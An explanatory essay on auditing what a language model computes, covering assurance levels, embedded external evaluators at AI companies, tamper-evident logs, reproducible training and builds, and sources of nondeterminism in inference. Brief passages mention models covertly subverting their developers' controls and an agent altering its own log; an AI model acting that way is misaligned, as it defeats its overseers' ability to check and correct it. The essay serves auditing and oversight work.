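# Auditing and reproducing what an AI system computes

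## What an audit of a model's computation has to establish

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, which produces a file of learned numbers called weights. A much shorter program uses the weights to turn a question into an answer. Anyone who has both the weights and the program can copy them and run them again. Yet most of what outsiders know about these models comes from indirect evidence, such as scores on sets of test questions, samples of answers, and explanations that researchers derive from a second, simpler model. Auditors who want to check a developer's claims therefore have to determine how much they can establish from the computation itself and how much must rest on samples.

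*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party that gives others assurance about an organisation's claims or its compliance with standards. It separates verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses a system's properties. The audits it proposes cover hardware, governance records and staff interviews as well as the model's computation, and it grades the confidence a finding deserves on four AI Assurance Levels. Exact checks look most promising for the computation.

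Suppose a developer announces a model, M, which has 8 billion weights and is "dense", meaning that every weight takes part in producing every piece of text. The developer claims that M scored 70% on a published test and that it never gives a certain forbidden answer, say a working recipe for a nerve agent. The first claim describes a finite number of runs that have already happened, while the second covers everything that anyone might type.

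### How a language model produces text

The program first splits the text into tokens, each a word, part of a word or a single character, and looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The program then turns each token number into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the lists through a series of layers, from 12 to more than 100 depending on the model. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each list, so "bank" after "river" gets different numbers from "bank" after "money". A feed-forward network then transforms each list separately. Nearly all of this work is multiplying by weights and adding the results.

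After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list of numbers into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example with a three-token vocabulary. After "The dog chased", the logits are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". To get probabilities, the program raises *e* to the power of each logit, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and divides each result by their sum, 11.22. The probabilities are 0.66 for "cat", 0.24 for "ball" and 0.10 for "car".

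Before that step, the program divides the logits by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the same three words get probabilities of 0.86, 0.12 and 0.02, so the program usually picks "cat"; at 2, they get 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19. Temperature 0 is a convention for always taking the token with the highest logit instead of drawing one, which engineers call greedy decoding. At any temperature above zero, the formula gives every token some probability, so "M never gives the forbidden answer" is literally false of any model that draws from the full vocabulary. Many systems, however, discard all but the most likely tokens before drawing. The developer therefore has to say which settings the claim assumes.

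Drawing a token requires a random number. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) treats that number as an external input, which makes the choice of token a deterministic function of its inputs. In the toy case, numbers from 0 to 0.66 could pick "cat", numbers from there to 0.90 "ball", and the rest "car", so a draw of 0.75 would always yield "ball". A random seed is the starting value from which a generator computes a series of such numbers, so the same seed gives the same series. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes the variant used by most current serving software, which adds seeded noise, scaled by the temperature, to the logits and picks the token with the highest total. Either way, the program appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until it produces a special end token or reaches a length limit.

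In theory, M's answer therefore follows completely from the weights, the program, the prompt, the settings and the seed. But Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the outputs of commercial services vary even at temperature 0. Barolo's claim that greedy decoding always returns identical output for identical input is right only about the mathematics. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 greedy runs of one input through one engine produced 80 different outputs. A major cause is rounding error, which changes with the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

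### The size of a full trace

If every step is arithmetic, an auditor could in principle write all of it down. The standard count, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also uses, is about two operations per weight per token, one multiplication and one addition. With 8 billion weights, M needs about 16 billion operations per token, or 16 trillion for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Attention over the earlier text and reading the prompt add more. Models that are not dense need fewer operations because they use only some of their weights for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights, which takes about 6 billion operations per token.

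At two bytes per result, the record of M's one answer would fill 32 terabytes. A person checking one step per second without a break would need about 500,000 years, but a computer can easily check the steps by redoing the arithmetic. The harder problem is understanding the record. A typical entry would be something like 0.0132 × −1.87 = −0.0247, added to a running total. Anyone can confirm that line with a calculator, but it doesn't explain why M refused a request.

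*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), which concerns AI research assistants, sets a standard that such a record would fail. It counts an assistant as auditable only if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them, and it excludes systems whose reviewers must re-run experiments or rebuild the reasoning from logs. That is too strict for arithmetic, where a re-run is a good check. It is about right for explanations, because a reader given sixteen trillion correct lines would still have to work out the explanation from them.

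### Terms for what an auditor can check

A system is auditable if its properties and records let an outsider check claims about it. A shop is auditable if it keeps its till receipts and bank statements, but not if it throws them away, however honest it is. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which makes the system's workings understandable to people. For example, a shop that shows its books only to one accountant, in confidence, can be auditable without being transparent.

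A computation is traceable if someone can record and check every step from input to output. For example, a teacher can go through long division in a school exercise book and find the line where it went wrong. M's computation is traceable in the same sense, but it is 16 trillion lines long.

Reproducibility comes in degrees, so a claim that a result is reproducible is incomplete until the developer names the level. A pocket calculator has bitwise reproducibility, meaning that the same inputs give the same output to the last bit. Opinion polls can have only statistical reproducibility, meaning that repeated runs agree within a stated margin. Two good polls taken in the same week question different people, but their results differ by only a few points. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Luv Verma, 2026) adds a level in between, at which the wording of answers may change as long as the outcome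 that matters, such as the number of correct answers, stays within a set tolerance. Verma reserves exact replay for tasks such as debugging and forensic audits.

A statistical proxy is a measurement that people use as evidence for a property they do not check directly. In a driving test, for example, an examiner watches less than an hour of driving, and the state infers years of adequate driving from it. M's 70% records how many answers were correct in one run, and it becomes a proxy as soon as anyone reads it as a measure of ability. Luv Verma's measurements show how misleading that reading can be. He gave the same model, Qwen3-8B, the same 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only the maximum length of an answer. It scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Both counts are correct, but every answer in the short run hit the limit, so that score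 reflected the limit and had almost nothing to do with mathematics.

### Four questions that need separate answers

An auditor of M can ask which program ran, whether the run can be repeated, why it gave this output, and what it will do on other inputs. These are separate questions, and answering one, however thoroughly, does not settle the next.

A customer who sends M a question over the internet may receive a reply from a smaller, cheaper model, or from M running with a fault in the serving software. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) uses the term computational integrity for the assurance that a computer actually ran the program its operator claims. Karvonen and colleagues report that some companies serving Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version on a coarse measure of how the model called outside tools. They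 also describe a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the most likely tokens from being selected, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English prompts. A proof of inference, which is a cryptographic proof that an output came from one particular model, would establish computational integrity for a single reply.

Knowing which file of weights ran doesn't establish where the file came from. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that no independent party can recompute a trained model and compare the result with the file on offer, so a developer's account of how it made M stays unchecked. A faithful run can also have false inputs. For example, a trusted computer can guarantee that it fetched a weather page correctly, but it can't guarantee that the page is accurate.

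An auditor who is sure about the program may still be unable to check its output. A post on the London School of Economics blogs gives the example of a computerised lottery whose code is public. A computer scientist can read the code and confirm that it is written to select at random. But the randomness came from the state of the machine at that moment, including things like the time of day, network traffic and mouse movements, and nobody can recreate that state to check the draw. An auditor would have the same problem with M if its operator did not keep the seed.

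If the auditor also has the seed and hardware on which the run repeats exactly, they can reproduce all of the arithmetic behind M's refusal to answer a question about a chemical. They still cannot tell whether the refusal depended on the chemical's name, the tone of the question or a line in the developer's standing instructions. To find out, somebody has to group billions of operations into a few parts that a person can follow. That grouping is a claim about the model, and it may be wrong even if every line of the trace is correct.

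Even if the explanation is correct and the refusal did depend on the chemical's name, this has been established for only one prompt. Someone who asks in Welsh, or describes the molecule without naming it, gives the model different input, and the mechanism that produced the refusal may not be involved. The auditor cannot test every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible prompts of ten tokens, and a machine that had tested a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^27. Proving that a computation was carried out correctly, explaining it and guaranteeing behaviour are three different achievements, and developers sometimes offer one when the listener wanted another.

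### Whether statistical evidence can verify a model

Some people hold that a system known only through statistics has not been verified at all. Their strongest example is an answer the system must never give. Suppose testers send M 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses every one. If M's true failure rate were 0.3%, it would still pass this test about one time in twenty, because 0.997^1,000 is roughly 0.05. The test therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, a failure rate of about 3,000 dangerous answers per million such requests. The calculation also assumes that later requests resemble the ones in the test, but an attacker looks for requests that don't.

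Others reply that medicine and engineering have always relied on statistical evidence, and that people sensibly trust both. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone understood how it works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose lead writers are Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, calls for real-world trials of AI's effects on mental health, with a cautious, graduated rollout "as in clinical trials". *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that exactness can also mislead. It says bitwise determinism is neither necessary nor sufficient for the reproducibility that matters, because a model's single greedy answer can look harmless even when the model has a substantial probability of giving unsafe answers, which only repeated sampling would reveal. Karvonen and colleagues, whose method for checking a provider's output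 is statistical, accept that an exact comparison works when the model, software and hardware are all held fixed. They expect statistical checks to remain necessary where providers use different hardware and software.

The comparison with medicine is useful, but it depends on two conditions. A drug trial is informative because manufacturers check batch by batch that pharmacy tablets have the same composition as those in the trial, and because patients are not looking for circumstances in which the drug fails. M can meet the first condition only if somebody establishes which program is running, so its test results are no more reliable than that check. M does not meet the second condition when determined users are looking for ways to make it fail.

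The disagreement over the 70% score is fairly mild. An auditor can re-run the test and count, which leaves only the question of how well the count measures ability. But no number of refusals can establish "never". The developer would have to prove that claim for a stated set of inputs and settings, or withdraw it and claim a low failure rate on a stated kind of request.

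## Getting access and recording the system so that a run can be repeated

An auditor who wants to check M's 70% first needs access to M. Most leading companies keep the weights of their best models secret, along with much of the surrounding software and instructions, so the developer decides what outsiders see. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant deeper access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

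The four AI Assurance Levels in that paper, AAL-1 to AAL-4, grade an audit by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Auditors of M might test the model through an account that the developer set up, and read the developer's own report of the 70%. At AAL-2, auditors get more non-public information and examine the whole company, so they depend less on its statements. Depending on the level and scope of the audit, they might interview staff and see the model's internals, the training process, governance records and how the company allocates computing power. At AAL-3 they take still less on trust, and at AAL-4 they can rule out any deception large enough to matter. An AAL-4 auditor of M would have to know, for instance, that the developer had not swapped in a better-behaved model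 for the audit. In January 2026 the paper put the best existing practice at AAL-1, recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, and judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final checkpoint, the saved copy of the weights that a company is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which tests whether models work covertly against their developers, points out that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, and that many depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model. Its example is an attack involving OpenAI's autonomous systems and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A test of the final checkpoint could not have caught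 the problem, because it began much earlier in development.

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to the resident examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what those categories cover.

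Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but readers can't check how it reached them, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

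Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) conducted an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under weaker terms that let Anthropic veto publication and redact anything. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report, so they could have revealed far less.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access. Later that month, the company published principles that included time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

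The four have quite different jobs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. METR will sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks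 this looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks of access at OpenAI, starting in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models, their unedited written reasoning, many old transcripts and a selection of OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce, which has editorial control of its report. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will disclose which requests for further access OpenAI refused, and it states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

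Critics made the same complaint. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the scopes are very narrow and that nobody can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. How much this limited access matters depends on the claim being audited. An auditor needs only the files to re-run M's test. But if the developer ran the test ten times and announced the best score, the files for that one run would look in order, and the auditor might learn about the other runs only from an employee willing to talk.

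### What to record about a run

Suppose M refused a question about a chemical in March, and an auditor wants to reproduce the refusal in June. The auditor needs a record of everything that went into the computation, starting with the weights. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, which can be used to identify the file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 64-character hash from M's 16-gigabyte weights file, and changing a single bit of the file produces a different hash. Anyone who has the March hash can check in June that they are running the same file.

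| What to record | What happens if the record leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | The auditor cannot tell a changed model from a changed setting |
| Number format | Many answers match, but some diverge partway through |
| Serving code and its version | Answers drift slightly, or go badly wrong if one version had a bug |
| Hardware | Logits differ in their last digits even when everything else matches |
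| System prompt | The refusal disappears, or the tone changes |
| Sampling settings | Answers vary more, or stop early |
| Seed | Repeated runs give different answers at temperatures above zero |
| Tools and their versions | An agent takes a different route or stops with an error |
| Retrieved documents | The original answer contains facts that today's web page lacks |
| State of the environment | A command that worked in March fails because a file has moved |

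The number format determines how coarsely the computer rounds. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format, the weight −1.87 from the sample line of M's trace becomes −1.8671875. Operators often store weights in four bits to save memory, which leaves only 16 possible values. If those values ran from −2 to 1.75 in steps of 0.25, the same weight would become −1.75. Rounding usually leaves the top token unchanged, but when the top two are nearly tied, it can reverse their order, and every later token is then computed from a different text.

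An auditor will notice some omissions from the record more easily than others. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the operator puts before the user's message. If it included an instruction to avoid chemistry, an auditor who sends M only the question will get an answer instead of a refusal and will know that something is missing. Many operators also put the date in the system prompt, so the same question asked on two days produces slightly different inputs. If the length limit is missing, an auditor could mistake its effect for a difference in ability, as would have happened in Luv Verma's mathematics test. Without the seed, an auditor can still calculate how likely the March answer was, but can't confirm that this particular draw occurred.

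The auditor needs the contents of documents and tool results, not just their addresses. If M searched the web before answering, the record should include the text that came back, because the page may have changed since. The software around the model also affects the result. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said a better harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent, could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

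Recording a model's name is not enough to repeat a run, because the company can change which version the name refers to. In October 2024, OpenAI switched the name gpt-4o from a version dated May 13 to one dated August 6, so the same program requesting gpt-4o before and after the change got two different models. Recording a dated name helps, but only until the company retires that version. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was withdrawing Codex, an early code-writing model used in many published experiments, though it later let researchers apply to keep using it. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep running the same version.

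Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions fail. A hash of the model file would make a good condition. The auditor could then report that M scored 70% with the file that has this hash and with these settings, and that the finding covers no other file or settings. But customers who use the model over the internet see only its answers, so they need another way to find out which file produced them.

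### Logs of what an agent did

Replay is harder when M works as an agent, taking actions through other software and reading the results. Suppose M reads a customer's email, looks up the order in a database and refunds €40. To replay this, the auditor needs the exact text M received at every step, its exact output, the name and arguments of each tool call, and the full result. The log must also record the time of each step, any approval by a human and, if several tools ran at once, the order in which their results arrived.

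The auditor then gives M the first input and compares its output with the log. If the output is a request for the same order, the auditor supplies the recorded database result and moves on to the next step, without contacting the real database or paying a second refund. If the request is for a different order, the log has no result for it and the replay stops. To continue, the auditor needs a copy of the whole database as it stood on the day of the original run. A single changed token can cause this, and the runs at temperature 0 showed that tokens can change even when all the recorded settings are the same.

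Such a log takes very little space. At four bytes per token, a million-token session takes four megabytes, while a full arithmetic trace for one 1,000-token answer takes 32 terabytes. The log can leave out the arithmetic because an auditor who has the weights can repeat it.

A log is weak evidence if the operator can edit it. After a bad refund, the company could delete the line in which M ignored a warning without leaving an obvious gap. An agent with broad access to a computer might also be able to alter its own log, so the log should be kept on a machine that the agent can't reach. A standard protection is to include the hash of each entry in the next one. If someone changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 41. Correcting that copy changes the hash of entry 41, so every later entry has to be changed too.

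A computer can recalculate a whole chain of hashes in moments, however, so the operator also has to give an outsider the latest hash at regular intervals. An operator that does this every hour can secretly rewrite at most the last hour of entries. The chain still can't reveal an action that the software never logged, or an entry that was false from the start. Transluce will have a similar difficulty if it wants to know whether the collection of OpenAI's old transcripts is complete.

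Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Other articles require companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, Article 12 requires the logs to include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

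For other high-risk systems, Article 12 requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, but it does not mention seeds, hashes of weights or protection against editing. A company might therefore comply and still leave an auditor unable to repeat a decision. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 12, to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety law, such as toys.

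### Repeating the training

Even a perfect record of M's answers doesn't show how the developer made M. At each step of training, the program takes a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts it, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a small early difference affects all later steps.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what determines the outcome of a training run: the training code, the data, the settings, the random numbers the program drew, the software versions and the hardware. Seeds determine the starting weights and the order in which the program shuffles the data. But in a large run many processors share the work, and the random numbers each one gets can depend on how the system schedules the work. The processors also add up their adjustments, and changing the order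 of addition changes the rounding.

Exact repetition is still possible. Hatta cites Chen and colleagues, who reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model exactly by recording the random choices made in training, replaying them and patching the operations that varied. The US Software Engineering Institute argues that people overstate the problem, since careful control of random seeds and parallel work removes much of it. PyTorch's developers, whose software is used for much of today's training, are more cautious. They write that training can be repeatable on a single platform and release, but they do not generally guarantee identical results between ordinary processors and graphics processors.

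Cost is a bigger obstacle for large models. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments to the weights. If M learned from 15 trillion tokens, its training took about 7 × 10^23 operations. A graphics processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 500,000 hours to repeat them, which costs $1 million at $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million on the same assumptions. The auditor would also need the same kind of hardware in the same arrangement. A mismatch at the end might mean that the developer had lied, or only that some processors had added numbers in a different order.

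With saved checkpoints, an auditor can test part of a training run without repeating all of it. Suppose M's developer saved the weights at 1,000 evenly spaced points and kept the data for each segment. An auditor could start from one checkpoint, train to the next and compare the result with the saved weights, using a thousandth of the compute of the full run. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the segments, an auditor who checked ten at random would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one segment were falsified, the chance would be 1%, and that segment might be where somebody slipped in harmful data. Cryptographers are also working on proofs that a training run followed its stated procedure, which would let an auditor check the run without repeating it.

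### Open models and reproducible builds

Outsiders can also check more of some "open" models than others. Anyone can download the weights of Qwen3-8B and Kimi K2, which is enough to calculate a hash, repeat an answer or study the model's internals, but not to confirm where the weights came from. For Pythia, a family of fairly small models, the research group EleutherAI also published the training code, the data in the order used for training, and 154 checkpoints for each model. An auditor with M's training data could search it for questions from the test on which M scored 70%. The result would matter to anyone who wants to treat that score as a measure of intelligence.

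Official definitions fall between these cases. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition requires the code, the weights and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. It doesn't require the data itself, because developers often have no right to redistribute private or copyrighted text. The Software Freedom Conservancy objects that an equivalent dataset is not the original. The highest of the three tiers in the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework requires the raw training data, intermediate checkpoints and log files. But Hatta points out that even releasing all 17 components on that framework's list doesn't ensure that somebody else can rebuild the same weights.

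Hatta's remedy comes from ordinary software. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a compiler turns it into the file that computers run. An attacker who controls the compiling machine can add something harmful to that file while the published source stays clean. In a "reproducible build", the developers keep every input the same so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Several people can then compile it independently and compare hashes, and a mismatch reveals tampering or a mistake. The Debian, Tails and NixOS projects have put years of work into this. Hatta wants the same for AI, with data, code and settings in place of source code and the weights in place of the compiled file. Hatta argues that since nobody can audit a trillion weights by reading them, the only available audit is to verify that the stated inputs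 produce the stated model.

That overstates the case, because auditors can also test a model and study its internals. The comparison with software has a practical weakness too, since volunteers can recompile a program on their own computers but very few organisations could retrain a frontier model to check somebody else's. Even an exact rebuild wouldn't show that the model is safe. If an attacker had planted text in M's training data, a second run would reproduce the damage, and the auditor would find it only by examining the data or the model's behaviour.

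The program that runs M is ordinary software, so M's developer could make its build reproducible with modest effort and publish its hash next to the hash of the weights. An auditor with the program, the weights, the prompt, the settings and the seed would have every input to M's answer except the hardware and the other requests M was handling at the time.

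## Getting the same output twice

An auditor who has every recorded input and runs M at temperature 0 on an ordinary server may still get several different answers to the same question. The computer rounds its numbers, so the order in which it adds them can change the result, and a busy server doesn't always use the same order.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, which works like scientific notation with a limited number of digits. Thinking Machines, an AI lab, illustrates the resulting rounding with numbers limited to three significant digits. The sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but the computer stores 1,250.

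When a computer adds two numbers of very different sizes, the smaller one disappears. Computing (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20, where 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros, gives 0 because the first addition loses the 0.1. Computing 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) instead gives 0.1, because the two large numbers cancel first. Thinking Machines also took four numbers and their negatives, shuffled the eight 10,000 times and added them up in each order. The correct total is zero, but the computer produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

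M does billions of additions for every token, so doing them in a different order can easily change the last digits of its logits. Usually the same token still has the highest logit.

### How a last digit changes the whole text

Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, repeatedly gave Qwen3-8B the same question at temperature 0 on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor and did not always get the same output. At the 280th step, one logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest change the bfloat16 format can represent at that size. This reversed the order of two competing tokens.

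Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how quickly two answers diverge once a different token changes the text the model is continuing. They sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again mixed with other traffic, and fixed every answer at 512 tokens. The two versions of an answer commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. But after the first differing token, most pairs had almost nothing in common.

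### Why the order changes

A graphics processor has many cores that work in parallel. According to the usual explanation, each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of the additions depends on which core finishes first. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in September 2025 that he, like many others, had been led to believe this.

Some programs do work that way, but Thinking Machines found that calculating a model's answer usually involves no such step. It tested the explanation by multiplying the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor. The calculation used parallel cores and rounding, yet all 1,000 results were identical to the last bit.

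Thinking Machines traced the variation to the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Servers combine requests to make much better use of the hardware, and the number in a batch rises and falls with traffic. A small program called a kernel performs each operation on the processor, and many kernels divide their work differently depending on the batch size.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. With one request running, the kernel keeps two cores busy by giving the first two numbers to one core and the last two to the other, then adding the subtotals. With four requests, each core has enough work to take whole sums, so one core adds all four numbers from left to right. Suppose the numbers are 100, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, and the computer keeps three significant digits. Adding from left to right gives 100, because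 each 0.3 is rounded away. With two cores, the subtotals are 100 and 0.6, and their sum, 100.6, rounds to 101.

Other customers' requests affect M's answer through the shape of the batch, such as how many requests it contains and how long they are, but not through their wording. The server would produce exactly the same outputs if it were given exactly the same set of requests, but a customer controls only one of those requests. The same problem occurs on ordinary processors and on Google's TPU chips.

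Changing the batch size does not always change the results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found groups of batch sizes that gave identical results while a model was generating text, although these groups became rarer as the text grew longer.

Qi and colleagues also got different texts on the H100 when a request ran alone, so batch size isn't the only cause. The variation stopped when they switched off the default attention kernel from NVIDIA's cuDNN library. They did not establish what happened inside that kernel, so cores finishing in a random order may still be the cause there. An auditor should therefore first check that a request running alone gives the same output every time.

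### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 235 billion weights. Each run generated 1,000 tokens. The runs produced 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the physicist's date of birth, May 11, 1918. At the 103rd token, 992 completions continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Since no version appeared more than 78 times, the 992 must have split again many times. When Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with kernels that always add in the same order, all 1,000 completions were the same.

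Both birthplaces are correct, and a reader might not care which one appears, but an agent's choice of action can matter more. Qi and colleagues tried 188 queries from a test of how models call outside tools, and for two of them the model made a different call when the batch shape changed. If M were handling refunds, a different call could contain a different order number.

### Making the order the same every time

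The special kernels are batch-invariant, meaning that a request's result does not depend on which other requests share its batch. Most of a model's operations already have this property because they treat each number separately. Thinking Machines had to fix the three operations that add up long lists of numbers.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token to keep its values in a convenient range, which requires the kernel to square every number in the list and take the average. In a large batch, each core handles whole lists. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so a fast kernel splits each list among several cores, which changes the order of addition. The simplest fix is never to split a list, even if that leaves some cores idle. Small batches finish quickly anyway, so the delay may be acceptable.

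Matrix multiplication, which applies the weights, is harder to repair without losing much speed. The kernel cuts the table of results into tiles and gives each tile to one core. A table of 1,024 by 1,024 results, cut into tiles of 128 by 128, makes 64 tiles. The H100s that Gond and colleagues used have 114 cores, so 50 would be idle. Fast kernels avoid this by splitting individual sums among cores, and for small batches they may also use different hardware instructions, which add in a different order. The repair is to divide the work the same way for every batch. This made Thinking Machines' kernel about 20% slower than NVIDIA's own library. Gond and colleagues measured a 63% loss of speed for one of the multiplications in Llama-3.1-8B.

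Attention needs two fixes because it adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens. Servers cache intermediate results for those tokens to avoid recalculating them. Suppose the kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens were new, it would need only four blocks, and the additions would be grouped differently. Thinking Machines makes one of these fixes by putting the new tokens into the cache before attention starts, so the kernel always processes one continuous list.

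The second repair changes how attention divides a long text among cores. An ordinary kernel splits the text into as many equal pieces as it needs to keep the cores busy, so a text of 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250 or, with different traffic, five of 200. Thinking Machines fixes the size of the pieces instead. At 256 tokens per piece, the same text always becomes three full pieces and one of 232, however busy the server is.

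### What batch invariance costs

Thinking Machines compared the speed of its batch-invariant version of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, with that of the ordinary version. In each test, Qwen3-8B generated 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens on one graphics processor. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds, and the first batch-invariant version took 55. A better attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than ordinary vLLM.

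Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, another open-source serving program, though on a different workload. Much of the improvement came from recording a long series of kernels once and launching them together, which made the deterministic mode about 2.8 times as fast. LMSYS also gave each request its own seed so answers repeat at temperatures above zero. LMSYS still called the mode significantly slower than normal and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

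Others have reported both larger and smaller slowdowns. Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode reduced the amount of text a server could produce by up to 74% on large models. Gond and colleagues showed that a single request for a repeatable answer can slow down all the others. Their server produced 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, because SGLang then had to use the slower kernels for the whole batch. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes custom batch-invariant kernels that add negligible overhead when generating text. The slowdown therefore seems to depend largely on how much work engineers put into the kernels, and they may have to repeat much of that work for new models and chips.

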